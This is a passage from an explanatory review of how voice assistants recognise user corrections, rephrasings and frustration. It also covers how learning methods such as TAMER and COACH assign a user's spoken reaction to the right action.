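They tested the new model on 5,463 sessions in which human annotators had found a rephrase that an older program had missed. It picked the right request in roughly 67–72% of them, compared with 40–45% for the best model that looked at two requests at a time. (Amazon published only ranges.) The time gaps added only 1.4 percentage points. In one session where they helped, the assistant heard "turn off appointment", and the user eventually got it to accept "turn off apartment". Twenty seconds later the user said "turn off alarm". The model mistook the alarm request for the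 correction when it didn't have the time gaps, but chose the apartment request when it did.

#### Similar requests that are new wishes

The hardest requests to classify are those that resemble the previous one because the user wants something else of the same kind. These examples come from the Google and Alexa studies.

| Earlier request, as transcribed | Later request | Researchers' label |
|---|---|---|
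| "Alarm ring" | "Arm ring", which switches on a Ring home alarm | Rephrase |
| "Open the blinds" | "Open the right blind" | Rephrase |
| "Weather in New York" | "Weather in Los Angeles" | New wish |
| "Play twenty one by Polo G" | "Play baby something by Polo G" | New wish |
| "How far is Twin Lakes Iowa from here?" | "How far is Fort Dodge Iowa from here?" | New wish |

The model from Wang, Gupta and colleagues wrongly treated the second Polo G request as a rephrase. Such errors usually happened when a user made similar requests in quick succession. The model raised false alarms in fewer than 4% of sessions without a rephrase, but those sessions were probably easy to classify, because the older program had labelled them with very high confidence.

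Some of the labels are debatable. The assistant could not find Twin Lakes, and Fort Dodge is in the same part of Iowa, so the user may have been working around the failure. Typed chat has the same problem. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), a user gets 20 ideas for summer camp themes and writes "give me 20 more". The paper classes this as another attempt at the same request, but the user may have liked the first 20 and wanted a longer list.

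An assistant could count a similar request as a complaint only when its earlier reply had probably failed. That would handle the weather and Polo G examples but miss cases like "Fearless", where the assistant confidently plays the wrong song and records a success.

### "No, I said Boston"

Explicit corrections look easier to detect, because they often begin with a recognisable phrase. Park and colleagues list "no, …" and "I said, …" among the signs of dissatisfaction. Don-Yehiya and colleagues, working with typed conversations, instructed a language model to separate corrections that include the right answer ("No, I said Tuesday, not Thursday") from complaints that don't ("That is incorrect") and from expressions of doubt ("Are you sure?").

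A rule that matches only the word "no" would also catch ordinary answers, such as a "no" to "Do you want the live version?" Spoken corrections are harder still to detect, because the recogniser must transcribe the correction accurately when it has just got the request wrong.

*Characterizing and Predicting Corrections in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Litman, Hirschberg and Swerts, 2006) examined corrections in 152 conversations between 39 students and TOOT, an experimental telephone service for train times. Of 2,328 user turns, 672 were corrections. The table shows how someone might correct TOOT after it fails to understand "I want to go to Boston on Sunday". The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words in the transcript, divided by the number of words the user spoke.

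| Type of correction | Example | Share of corrections | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the request | "I want to go to Boston on Sunday" | 39% | 45% |
| Leaves something out | "I want to go to Boston" | 32% | 52% |
| Puts it another way | "To Boston on Sunday" | 19% | 72% |
| Adds something | "To Boston on Sunday at 8 p.m." | 8% | 90% |

TOOT was worst at recognising the corrections that contained the most new information, partly because it could accept only phrases its designers had listed, and they had listed expected answers to its questions but not corrections. Modern recognisers accept unrestricted speech, so these error rates are out of date, but how people correct machines may have changed less.

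#### Why speaking more clearly can backfire

The students' corrections also sounded different from their other turns. On average, they lasted 1.16 seconds longer, reached a pitch 18 hertz higher and came after a pause that was 0.19 seconds longer. They were also louder in the measurements, although the paper's conclusion calls them softer.

Many of these are signs of over-articulation, the slow, loud, exaggerated speech people use when someone has misheard them. Two of the researchers listened for it and found it in 52% of corrections and 12% of other turns. TOOT misrecognised 70% of the over-articulated corrections and 52% of the other corrections.

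A recogniser learns what words sound like from recordings of mostly ordinary speech, in which "want to" runs together and the vowels are short. When a user separates the words, stretches the vowels and raises their pitch, the sounds match the recordings less well, and a pause inside "Bos-ton" can look like a gap between two words. The user hears another wrong answer and tries even harder. TOOT got 43% of the travel details wrong in first corrections, 57% in second attempts and 63% in third attempts, with no steady trend after that.

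Over-articulation cannot be the whole explanation, because 41% of the misrecognised corrections did not sound over-articulated to the researchers. A name that is hard to recognise is also still hard to recognise when the user repeats it. More recently, Tulsiani, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *An Efficient Self-Learning Framework For Interactive Spoken Dialog Systems*, found repeated or reworded requests in about 15% of the voice-assistant interactions they analysed at Amazon. Two recognisers had word error rates 11% and 15% higher on the requests that users went on to repeat or reword than on a random sample. These error rates are for the original requests, so they do not show whether careful speech still causes errors.

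#### Detecting a correction

The acoustic differences that hinder speech recognition can help identify a correction. Litman and colleagues used a program that learns if-then rules from labelled turns. Its best rules misclassified 15.7% of turns, compared with 29.0% for labelling every turn "not a correction". The rules identified 71% of the corrections, and 75% of the turns they flagged were corrections.

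The most important rule flagged a turn that lasted at least 3.9 seconds and was at most 54% silence, if the recogniser had low confidence in the turn before it. In the data, this rule was right 153 times and wrong 10 times. Like Levitan and Elson's program, it combined a sign that something had gone wrong with a sign that the user was reacting.

Rules that used only pitch, loudness and timing misclassified 19.7% of turns, and rules that used only the recogniser's output misclassified 16.4%. An assistant might not need to wait for the end of the sentence. Litman and colleagues cite a 2001 experiment by Katrin Kirchhoff in which the first half of a turn was as useful as the whole, perhaps because people tend to put "no" at the start.

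### Measuring tone of voice

Software measures tone from the sound wave. Pitch comes from how many times a second the wave repeats. If *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>N</sub> are the recorded values of the wave, two common measures of strength are

loudness = (|*x*<sub>1</sub>| + … + |*x*<sub>N</sub>|) / *N*

energy = (*x*<sub>1</sub>² + … + *x*<sub>N</sub>²) / *N*

Squaring gives brief loud moments more weight. Both values also depend on the speaker's normal voice and distance from the microphone, so a raw value gives little information. A system can record the user's average μ and standard deviation σ in calm speech, and express each new value *x* as (*x* − μ)/σ. A result of 2 means the value is two standard deviations above that person's calm average.

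*Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (Knierim, Mitra and colleagues, 2024) tested what such measurements reveal when the words barely vary. The first study had 14 pairs of people. One person in each pair watched a simulated robot that had to carry a nut to a squirrel and avoid three bombs, and could say only "yes" or "no". The other person couldn't see the nut, the squirrel or the bombs, and steered the robot by listening to those words. The speakers believed they were teaching a machine.

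Thirteen of the 14 teachers said "no" significantly louder and with more energy than "yes", and seven used a significantly different pitch. Some of this may come from the words themselves, since "yes" ends in a quiet hiss and "no" does not. Across the whole group, there was no reliable relationship between how strongly the teachers spoke and how good the move was. For two teachers, stronger praise went with better moves and stronger criticism with worse ones, but for a third the relationship was reversed. The researchers had asked everyone to speak as if to a two-year-old, which probably exaggerated their tone.

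In the second study, one person played three Atari games for ten minutes each while saying "yes" and "no" as feedback for a learning program. "No" was again louder than "yes". Pitch did not distinguish the two words, but in two of the games it correlated with the score. A higher-pitched "yes" went with larger gains (correlations of 0.20 and 0.37), and a higher-pitched "no" with worse results (−0.77 and −0.38).

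Knierim and colleagues then added the recordings to the training of game-playing programs. The average score rose from 414 to 663 in Ms. Pac-Man, from 679 to 704 in Seaquest and from 1,235 to 1,781 in Space Invaders. The baseline training used no speech, so the gain could have come from the words, the pitch or both. A small test with data from the first study isolated the effect of tone better. Adding tone to the words improved learning for three of the four teachers. Tone may therefore help show how strongly someone objects, but an assistant would have to learn each person's habits first.

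### Why "oh my God" has no fixed meaning

A user might groan "oh my God" when the assistant plays Pink Floyd for the second time, or shout it with delight when it finally plays Taylor Swift. "No way" can express refusal or pleasant surprise. A transcript leaves out tone, so a text-only program must give both uses of a phrase the same score. If 60% of the people who say "oh my God" are complaining, the program can do no better than to treat them all as complaining, which is wrong 40% of the time. More training data would not help. The program needs the user's tone or context such as what the assistant had just done and whether the user then turned the music up or off.

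Michael, Ellis and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Voice Matter?*, found the same problem in real telephone calls between patients and an automated clinical assistant. Two patients gave the same answer, "Some of the time", to similar questions. Annotators who heard the calls judged one patient frustrated and the other not. Most of the researchers work for Ufonia, whose service they studied.

Short answers like these are common. About 59% of patients' turns were one or two words long, compared with 13% in IEMOCAP, a widely used collection of acted speech. The researchers tested five audio-capable language models on 714 turns from 30 calls, chosen because frustration seemed likely. When the models received only transcripts, each flagged three or four of the 39 one-word turns that annotators had labelled frustrated. The annotators agreed with each other almost as often on one-word turns as on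 long ones, although, unlike the models, they heard the surrounding conversation.

Giving the models the recordings did not reliably solve the problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 23 of the 39 turns when prompted to pay attention to the patient's delivery, but only four with a general prompt that was the same for audio and text. The newer Gemini 3.8 Flash and two small open models were less accurate with audio than with transcripts, even with the prompt about delivery.

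### Acted anger and everyday frustration

Tests with actors can make audio models look better at recognising an angry tone than they are. In *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, Luo, Lu and Salam (2026) used synthetic speech to vary words and voice separately. They generated 353 questions with neutral or frustrated wording, each in a neutral and a mildly frustrated voice, and asked eight models to judge only the tone.

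| What the models heard | How often they detected frustration or anger |
|---|---|
| Neutral words in a strongly angry actor's voice | 73–100% in seven models, 21% in the eighth |
| Neutral words in a mildly frustrated synthetic voice | At most 3.1% in any model |
| Frustrated words | 40–75% |

People could only just hear the mild frustration. Ten listeners labelled 56% of the frustrated voices as frustrated, but also 25% of the neutral ones. Synthetic frustration may also differ from real frustration.

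Luo and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activations of the two open models. In the part that first processes sound, the probes identified the frustrated version of a question 67% and 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Where the models produced their answers, accuracy fell to 61% and 54%. Some information about tone therefore reached the models but faded before it could affect the answer, which suggests that different training might preserve it.

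Sarcasm and wordless sounds are also difficult. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, asked models to choose the speaker's emotion from a list. On sarcastic and ironic speech, five models were right 36–39% of the time, while always choosing the most common emotion would have scored 39%. On laughs, sighs and similar sounds, they scored 16–23%, while always choosing the most common emotion would have scored 33%. An assistant built on one of these 2025 models would probably miss a groan. In *SpeechParaling-Bench* (2026), misunderstood vocal cues accounted for 43.3% of models' failures in situational dialogue.

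Zhang, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *VoxEmo*, compared acted speech with more natural speech across 35 collections in 15 languages. They trained an open model, Qwen2-Audio, on each collection and scored it with macro-F1, an F1 score that weights every emotion equally. The model averaged 66.0 out of 100 on acted speech and 40.1 on recordings from podcasts, television and other media. Some television speech is scripted, so the gap could be wider for ordinary conversation.

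Word choice explains part of the difference. Actors often read the same neutral sentence in every emotion, so only the voice conveys the emotion, whereas people speaking naturally tend to choose words that fit their mood. Before any extra training, asking Qwen2-Audio to write a transcript first lowered its scores on 22 of the 28 acted collections but raised them on six of the seven natural ones. Combei (2025), in *On the Contribution of Lexical Features to Speech Emotion Recognition*, likewise found that words alone could match or beat acoustic models on natural emotional speech. An assistant can therefore learn a good deal from the transcript of a long complaint. Tone matters most for a single word such as "fine", where current models are least dependable.

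### Whose corrections go unheard

All these methods work less well for people whose speech the recogniser often gets wrong. Accent, dialect, age and speech disorders can affect recognition, and average scores hide the differences. Litman and colleagues compared only native and non-native English speakers. The two groups made similar numbers and types of corrections, but native speakers' corrections were faster, shorter and higher in pitch relative to their first turn in the task. The groups did not differ in this way in their other turns. A detector trained on only one group's corrections could therefore misjudge the other's.

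Tulsiani and colleagues note that recognisers struggle with rare words and proper nouns, so a user whose friends or favourite singers have unusual names will probably need to correct the assistant more often. To understand the correction, the assistant then has to recognise the same difficult name.

A small calculation with assumed inputs shows how these disadvantages combine. Suppose that the recogniser gets 5% of one user's words wrong and 20% of another's, and that errors in different words are independent. The chance of getting all four words of "no, I said Boston" right is 0.95<sup>4</sup>, or 81%, for the first user and 0.80<sup>4</sup>, or 41%, for the second. Suppose also that each user makes 100 requests, that 10 of the first user's and 30 of the second's go wrong, and that each user corrects every error once.

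| Per 100 requests | First user | Second user |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that go wrong | 10 | 30 |
| Corrections recognised in full | 8 | 12 |
| Corrections lost or garbled | 2 | 18 |

If the recogniser misses the "no", the correction can look like a new request. If it turns "Boston" into "Austin", the assistant may confidently make a second mistake. Tone is an unreliable substitute for the words, because someone who always speaks slowly and at length could trigger a rule like TOOT's with ordinary requests. The second user has three times as many failures as the first, but an engineer who counted only fully recognised corrections would find one and a half times as many.

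## Finding which action the user was reacting to

An assistant that recognises an angry "no!" still has to work out which action the user was angry about, because by then it may have finished one and started another. Researchers encountered this problem, called credit assignment, when they began training game characters and robots with interactive reward. Most of their trainers pressed buttons or moved a mouse, knew that they were teaching, and watched the learner closely. People using a voice assistant at home do none of these things, so the methods apply to speech better than the measurements do.

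### How TAMER learns from approval

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced TAMER, a method for learning to predict how much a trainer will approve of each action. The trainer's signals can be key presses or a spoken "yes" or "no". They become numbers such as +1 and −1, and the program gets no other reward. At each time step it follows the same routine:

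1. If the trainer has just given feedback, divide it among the recent actions, according to how likely each one was to have prompted it.
2. Compare the feedback with the prediction for those actions, and adjust the prediction to reduce the error.
3. Predict the feedback for every action now available, and take the action with the highest prediction.

When the trainer gives no feedback, the program skips the first two steps, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention.

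Most reinforcement learning programs add up the rewards they expect in the future, but TAMER considers only the feedback it expects for its next action because, Knox and Stone argue, the trainer has already thought about the consequences. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, they also found that people tend to give more praise than blame, so a program that values future praise highly can repeat a loop of actions to collect it and never finish the task. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013) acknowledge in *Teaching Agents with Human Feedback* that TAMER's approach requires the trainer to micromanage.

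#### Dividing the blame

Let *f*(*x*) be the probability density of a reaction delay of *x* seconds. If "start" and "end" are how many seconds before the feedback an action started and ended, its share of the credit or blame is

*c* = ∫<sub>end</sub><sup>start</sup> *f*(*x*) d*x*

Each recent action's share is the probability that the trainer was reacting to something that happened during that action. The shares add up to 1. Knox and Stone set *f* to zero for delays below 0.2 seconds because they assumed that nobody reacts faster.

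Suppose delays are spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds, so *f*(*x*) is 1/0.6 in that range and zero elsewhere. A user who says "No!" at 10.0 seconds was reacting to something that happened between 9.2 and 9.8 seconds. Actions A and B each overlap with that window for 0.3 seconds, so each gets 0.3/0.6, or half, of the blame.

| Action | Time | Share if the system logs "No!" at 10.0 s | Share if it logs "No!" at 10.5 s |
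|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.0–9.5 s | 50% | 0% |
| B | 9.5–10.0 s | 50% | 50% |
| C | 10.0–10.5 s | 0% | 50% |

The last column shows the result if the system uses the time when the speech recogniser delivered the word, half a second late. Action A then gets no blame, and half of the blame goes to action C, which had not begun when the user spoke. Alibaba's telephone system had a similar lag. A system that learns from speech therefore needs the time when the user started the word.

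In the simplest version of TAMER, the program keeps one predicted score for each action. If the scores for A and B are both 0 and "No!" counts as −1, the error is −1. With a learning rate of 0.2 and the credit split equally, each score falls by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. If only B was wrong, A's score should not have fallen. Praise for A on other occasions can make up for this, but if A nearly always comes just before B, it is much harder for the program to learn which one the trainer dislikes.

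Knox and Stone tested TAMER on two games. In Tetris, the program placed less than one piece a second, so trainers could judge each placement separately. Programs trained by nine people averaged about 66 cleared lines in their third game, while another learning program cleared 5. Some methods that learned without a trainer eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but they made no progress in their first 500 games. In Mountain Car, the program had to rock a car out of a valley and acted every 0.15 seconds, so each key press applied to three or four actions. TAMER still learned faster at first than a standard algorithm, although a well-tuned version of that algorithm caught up after five attempts.

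Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, later extended the method to deep neural networks, which can learn from screen images.

### Reactions that come early

TAMER assumes that people react to what the learner has just done. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) found that people also use feedback to say what should happen next. They asked 18 people to teach Sophie, a simulated robot, to bake a cake. Participants could send only positive or negative messages with a mouse, and could click an object to show what a message was about.

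The instructions described the messages as feedback, but 15 of the 18 participants praised the bowl or the tray while it sat empty on the shelf. The recipe didn't call for leaving it there, so the researchers concluded that the participants meant "use this next". For eight people, fewer than half of the messages about objects concerned the last object Sophie had used. TAMER would have credited the praise for the bowl or tray to whatever Sophie had just done.

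On average, 69.8% of participants' messages were positive. Most people favoured praise even in the first quarter of training, before Sophie was doing well. This preference for praise probably does not carry over to assistants. In the typed ChatGPT conversations described earlier, dissatisfied reactions outnumbered satisfied ones by more than two to one, perhaps because those users wanted an answer and were not trying to encourage a pupil.

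Tsui, Scassellati and colleagues (2009), in *How people talk when teaching a robot*, provide closer evidence, because their participants spoke freely. People talked to a robotic dinosaur as it chose toy buildings to knock down, and they did not wait for it to finish before commenting. The researchers divided the comments into three phases:

| Phase | When the person speaks | What "no" would mean |
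|---|---|---|
| Direction | Before the robot acts | Don't choose that one |
| Guidance | As the robot shows what it intends to do | Don't go ahead |
| Feedback | After the robot has acted | That was wrong |

A robot that treats every "no" as feedback on its last completed action will misattribute objections made before it finishes the next one. People could see which building the robot dinosaur was approaching, but a smart speaker rarely shows what it is about to do, so these early objections may be less common at home. They are most likely when an assistant announces its plans, as in "Playing 'Fearless' by Pink Floyd".

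*Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* (Knox, Stone and Breazeal, 2012) describes a version of TAMER that uses early reactions, which it compares to shouting at a child who is walking towards a dangerous street but has not yet done anything wrong. In the prototype, a wheeled humanoid robot called Nexi says its next move, such as "left", while still carrying out the current one. The trainer has one pair of buttons for the current move and another for the announced move. The program keeps a separate list of announced moves and divides feedback among them with the same delay formula.

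The robot can then learn to avoid a mistake without making it. The paper describes the design but doesn't compare it with ordinary TAMER. The researchers hoped that tone of voice would eventually show which kind of feedback a person meant, so trainers wouldn't need the extra buttons. Current models interpret tone poorly, so an assistant would do better to rely on timing and the words that follow.

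#### When the learner and the trainer see different things

Feedback on a finished action can also be credited to the wrong one. In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, by Knox, Stone and Breazeal, the robot Nexi learned five behaviours, including approaching an object and turning away from it. Its motors took time to respond, so the trainer could still be seeing and judging a forward movement after the program had chosen a turn. The program then credited the trainer's button press to the turn. To address this, the researchers made each turn last 2.5 seconds and every other action 1.5 seconds, which gave the trainer time to see and judge it.

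Nearly all the failed training sessions failed because the trainer was wrong about what the robot was doing or sensing. The trainer was the paper's first author, who knew the system well, so ordinary users would probably make more of these errors.

### Reactions that come late

People also put off objecting. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, had people supervise a simulated car and take control when it drove badly. Sometimes the supervisors reacted too late, and sometimes they saw a mistake but waited to see whether the car would recover. If a supervisor takes over just before the car hits a tree, the car learns how to avoid trees but not how to stay on the road.

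In the researchers' model, a supervisor adds up the errors over a window of recent steps and intervenes when the total passes a threshold α:

error<sub>1</sub> + error<sub>2</sub> + … + error<sub>*w*</sub> > α

An attentive supervisor has a lower threshold than a distracted or trusting one. A user who tolerates a slow reply and a long announcement but shouts "stop" when the wrong song starts would fit this model well. The shout comes right after the song starts, although all three annoyances contributed to it.

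Zhu and colleagues tried treating all 30 steps before each takeover as mistakes. This simple remedy worked badly, probably because those steps included good driving as well as bad. They got better results by asking supervisors to rate how late each takeover was, on a four-level scale from a minor mistake to a crash that the supervisor could no longer prevent.

The ratings let the program compare stretches of driving. A stretch that made a supervisor take over should contain more error than one that an equally or more attentive supervisor allowed to continue. If the program estimates the total errors of two stretches as *C*<sub>1</sub> and *C*<sub>2</sub>, it gives the first a probability of being worse of

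P = *e*<sup>*C*<sub>1</sub></sup> / (*e*<sup>*C*<sub>1</sub></sup> + *e*<sup>*C*<sub>2</sub></sup>)

It adjusts its estimates for individual actions until these probabilities match the supervisors' behaviour. Over many comparisons, actions that appear mainly in bad stretches get most of the blame.

On a simulated highway, the car trained with the new method crashed or left the road in 34% of drives, compared with 85% for a standard method that only copied the supervisors' driving and 100% for an older method that did not allow for delay. When the researchers replaced the supervisors' own ratings with a preset guess at the delay, the new method's rate rose to 58%. The new method's advantage was smaller at a roundabout (24%, compared with 30–40% for the other methods) and at an intersection (40%, compared with 44–46%).

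The highway result also relied on more than 2,200 takeovers. An assistant could collect that many complaints from a large number of users, but it would have to ask them how long after the action each complaint came.

### Feedback that depends on the learner's history

The participants who talked to the robotic dinosaur also changed what they said according to how well it had done so far. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested this effect directly by asking people online to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing forbidden squares. In the last of three rounds, everyone saw the dog take the same mediocre route, which avoided the forbidden squares but was longer than necessary. The groups differed only in how the dog had behaved in the first two rounds.

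| Earlier behaviour | Average feedback on the first step of the last round (−50 to 50) |
|---|---|
| Bad: crossed the forbidden squares | +9.8 |
| Mediocre: took the same long route | −18.3 |
| Good: took the best route | −10.8 |

People rewarded the step when it was an improvement and punished it otherwise. In TAMER, feedback is a fixed score for an action in a given situation, so these reactions would contradict each other.

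MacGlashan and colleagues' alternative, COACH, treats feedback as a judgement relative to what the learner usually does. Reinforcement learning has a standard measure of this, called the advantage:

*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*)

Here *Q* is the total future reward expected from taking action *a* in situation *s* and then behaving as usual, and *V* is the total expected from behaving as usual from the start. For example, the assistant plays Pink Floyd seven times in ten when a user who wants Taylor Swift says "play Fearless". If the right song is worth 1 and the wrong one −1, its average reward is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4.

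| How often it plays Taylor Swift | Usual result | Advantage of Taylor Swift | Advantage of Pink Floyd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.4 | +1.4 | −0.6 |
| 90% | +0.8 | +0.2 | −1.8 |

As the assistant improves, the user should give less praise for the right song and more blame for the wrong one, although neither song has changed. COACH uses the feedback *f* directly to make the action more or less likely. If θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy π, and α is now the learning rate, the change is

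Δθ = α × *f* × ∇<sub>θ</sub>π(*s*, *a*) / π(*s*, *a*)

Changing θ in the direction of the gradient ∇<sub>θ</sub>π makes the action more likely. Positive feedback always makes an action more likely, negative feedback always makes it less likely, and silence leaves its probability unchanged.

This avoids a failure in TAMER. Suppose a trainer has rewarded a robot so heavily for staying still that TAMER predicts a score of 5 for staying and 3 for moving forward. The robot stays still, and the trainer gives it a single +1. Because 1 is lower than the predicted 5, TAMER lowers the score for staying. If that score falls below 3, the reward for staying still makes the robot move. MacGlashan and colleagues produced this effect on a real robot.

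The dog experiment only partly supports COACH. A dog that keeps taking its usual route has an advantage of about zero, so COACH predicts roughly neutral feedback, but people gave the steadily mediocre dog clearly negative feedback. They also did not punish the dog that had got worse any more than the steady one. People seem to judge a dog's behaviour against both what it did before and what they want it to do.

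In simulations, each method did best with the kind of feedback it was designed for. TAMER was slightly better when the feedback marked each action as right or wrong. When the feedback followed the advantage, COACH did best and 29% of TAMER runs never improved. On the real robot, COACH learned all five behaviours the researchers tried, each in under two minutes, and TAMER learned three. But the trainer was one of the researchers and used techniques that suited COACH.

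COACH applies feedback to the action taken about 0.2 seconds earlier and gives actions before that less weight, multiplying by a factor λ for each step further back. On the robot, which acted every 0.033 seconds, the ordinary rewards used λ = 0.95, so the weight halved about every 0.45 seconds. A special +4 reward used λ = 0.9999, which takes almost four minutes to halve the weight, so the trainer could use it to praise a whole sequence of actions. Assistant users have no such button, but they can say which action they meant, as in "no, I meant the lights, not the song".

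*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Advise, a method that treats each reaction as evidence about which action is correct. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) converts live scores into comparisons between actions taken within a short period, so that changes in a trainer's standards, such as becoming stricter over an hour, do less damage.

Because of the history effect, the same reaction from two voice assistant users can mean different things. Someone whose assistant has failed all week may say "finally!" to a mediocre answer that makes another user groan. If a company pooled their reactions without accounting for each user's recent experience, the data would reflect users' expectations as much as the quality of the answers.

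### What an assistant's user may be objecting to

A robot usually does one visible thing at a time, but an assistant's response has several features that a user may dislike. For example, a user might finish asking for "Fearless" at 0 seconds. The assistant takes four seconds to reply, spends five seconds announcing the Pink Floyd song, and starts the music at 9 seconds. The user says "No!" at 10 seconds. With reaction delays of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, TAMER's formula attributes the "No!" entirely to the music, whatever the user was objecting to.

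| What the user disliked | When it happened | Share of the blame |
|---|---|---|
| The song | From 9.0 s | 100% |
| The long announcement | 4.0–9.0 s | 0% |
| The assistant's voice | 4.0–9.0 s | 0% |
| The slow reply | 0–4.0 s | 0% |
| The assistant switching off a lamp | A minute earlier | 0% |

Even if the song was the problem, the assistant made the mistake before 4.0 seconds, when it chose the recording. Timing can at best identify what the user noticed, and engineers need other evidence to find which component caused it.

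The 0.2-to-0.8-second range is also doubtful for speech, because it comes from people who were watching a screen or a robot with a finger on a button. A user who objects aloud has to hear enough of a sentence to understand it, decide that it is wrong and begin to speak. In ordinary conversation, people mostly let the other speaker finish before questioning or correcting them, so a polite user's objection might come several seconds after the words that caused it. None of the studies above measured these delays for a voice assistant. A wider range would be more likely to include the action the user objected to, but it would also spread the feedback over more actions and give less information about each one.

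### What the user actually heard

Users can object only to the part of an answer they have heard. Speech models often generate an answer much faster than the device plays it, as OpenAI notes in its developer documentation. So when a user interrupts, the system may have a complete answer on record while the user has heard only the opening.

OpenAI's *Realtime conversations*, a guide to building voice applications, explains how to remove the unplayed part of an interrupted reply from the conversation. On phone calls and WebRTC connections, a standard system for live audio in web browsers, OpenAI's server controls the audio waiting to be played and can determine how much has played. With WebSocket, a more basic type of connection, the developer's application has to stop the audio and report how many milliseconds the user heard.

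The model cannot match its text to the audio precisely, so the system deletes text the user may not have heard instead of ending the transcript at the right word. This keeps unheard words from confusing the rest of the conversation, but it leaves no exact written record of what the user was objecting to. The deletion may not always work. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *RealTime API interruptions don't properly trim the transcript*, a developer reported that transcripts often kept five to ten seconds of speech the user never heard, though OpenAI may have fixed this since.

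A system can link a correction to the wrong word, or to none, if it uses the times at which words were generated instead of the times at which they were spoken. Suppose an assistant generates a 30-word answer in three seconds and speaks it over 12 seconds, starting almost at once. The user says "no" four seconds into the speech. With delays of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, the user was reacting to something said between 3.2 and 3.8 seconds in, around the eighth to tenth word. A system that links the correction to the latest generated word would choose the thirtieth, which the user never heard. Applying the delay formula to generation times would match no word, because the assistant had finished generating the answer before that window began.

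To divide blame among the words of a spoken answer, a training method needs to know when the loudspeaker played each word. Even with this timing, the user may have objected to the sentence as a whole.

### Dividing blame between memory and the reply

Some assistants keep notes on a user's preferences and add the most relevant ones to a language model's input. If the user dislikes the reply, the assistant may have chosen the wrong notes, or the model may have failed to use the right ones. In *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*, Hao, Mehri and colleagues (2026) describe a method called VARS that divides the blame between these two causes. They tested it on typed maths and programming tasks with simulated users.

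VARS learns a list of numbers for each user that influences the choice of notes, and leaves the language model unchanged. The reward *r* comes from the user's next message, where words such as "incorrect" or "redo" count as −1 and words such as "thanks" count as up to +1. If that message is on a different topic, the system reduces the reward, because the user may not be commenting on the previous reply.

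The system then calculates how much of the reaction to apply to its choice of notes:

adjustment = *g* × (*r* − *b*)

Here *b* is a running average of the user's past rewards, so VARS, like COACH, compares a reaction with what is normal. The weight *g* depends on how similar the chosen notes are to the request.

| Reaction | Chosen notes | *g* | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly negative | None similar to the request | 0.9 | The system chose the wrong notes |
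| Strongly negative | At least one clearly similar | 0.2 | The model failed to use a good note |
| Positive | At least one similar | 0.6 | The notes helped |
| Positive | None similar | 0.3 | The model did well without them |

If a user's average reward is 0.2 and the next message contains "incorrect", *r* − *b* is −1.2. The adjustment is −1.08 if no note was similar to the request and −0.24 if one was.

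Hao and colleagues tested the effect of these weights by repeating the updates on logged conversations with *g* fixed at 1, which attributed every bad reply entirely to the choice of notes. The list of numbers grew to more than five times its normal size and pointed in a very different direction, with a similarity of 0.41 to the original. This shows that the weights have a large effect on what the system learns, but not that they assign blame correctly, because the researchers compared the result with VARS's own output rather than the true causes of the complaints.

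The full method completed 55.2% of tasks, compared with 52.0% for a version that chose notes without learning from reactions. It ran out of turns in 26.4% of sessions, compared with 44.3%. These figures reflect everything VARS learns, so they do not show how much the division of blame contributed.

The rule can also misplace blame, as the "Fearless" example shows. Suppose the assistant has a note from an earlier music request that the user likes Pink Floyd. The note is similar to the new request, so after a complaint VARS would put only a small part of the blame on it and treat the complaint as a sign that the model had failed to use it properly. In fact, the note would have caused the mistake because the model followed it exactly.

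## Stopping and correcting the assistant on the spot

An assistant often has to react to an objection before it can tell what the user objected to. Most evidence on how well assistants do this comes from 2026 tests that used synthetic or recorded speech. The evidence on making a correction last comes from typed tasks and taps on a screen, so it applies less directly to speech.

### From pause to reply

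Suppose a user asks an assistant to send £200 to Alex. The assistant says, "Sending £200 to Alex Smith from your savings account", and the user says "No, the other Alex" over the last few words. A careful assistant would take five steps:

1. **Pause the speech.** The assistant goes quiet but keeps its place in the sentence.
2. **Hold the payment.** Silencing the voice does not do this, because a separate program makes the transfer. If the payment has already left, the assistant should try to cancel it.
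3. **Record what the user heard.** The user heard the name but perhaps not the account, so the objection is probably not about the account.
4. **Interpret the correction.** "The other Alex" changes the recipient and leaves the amount alone.
5. **Revise, ask or resume.** If the user knows one other Alex, the assistant changes the name and reads it back. If there are several, it asks which one. If the "no" came from the television, it carries on from where it stopped.

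The first two steps must come before the assistant understands the correction, so they should be easy to reverse. In *Continuously Predicting and Processing Barge-in During a Live Spoken Dialogue Task*, Selfridge, Arizmendi and colleagues (2013) built a system that could reverse its decisions in this way. The standard method at the time decided once whether a sound was a barge-in and acted on that decision regardless of context. Their system kept updating a prediction and used it to choose whether to pause, continue or resume speaking. In live use by the public, it had higher task success and efficiency than the standard method. These results cover interruptions of every kind, so they do not show how well the system handled objections.

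### What assistants say after an interruption

In *IHBench*, Salimi, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested the last two steps, interpreting the interruption and replying to it. They used language models to write 45 conversations in which an assistant leads a customer through a fixed procedure, such as booking a home inspection after a disaster. The simulated customers interrupt 428 times, in six ways. At each interruption, the tested model receives the conversation so far and produces the next reply.

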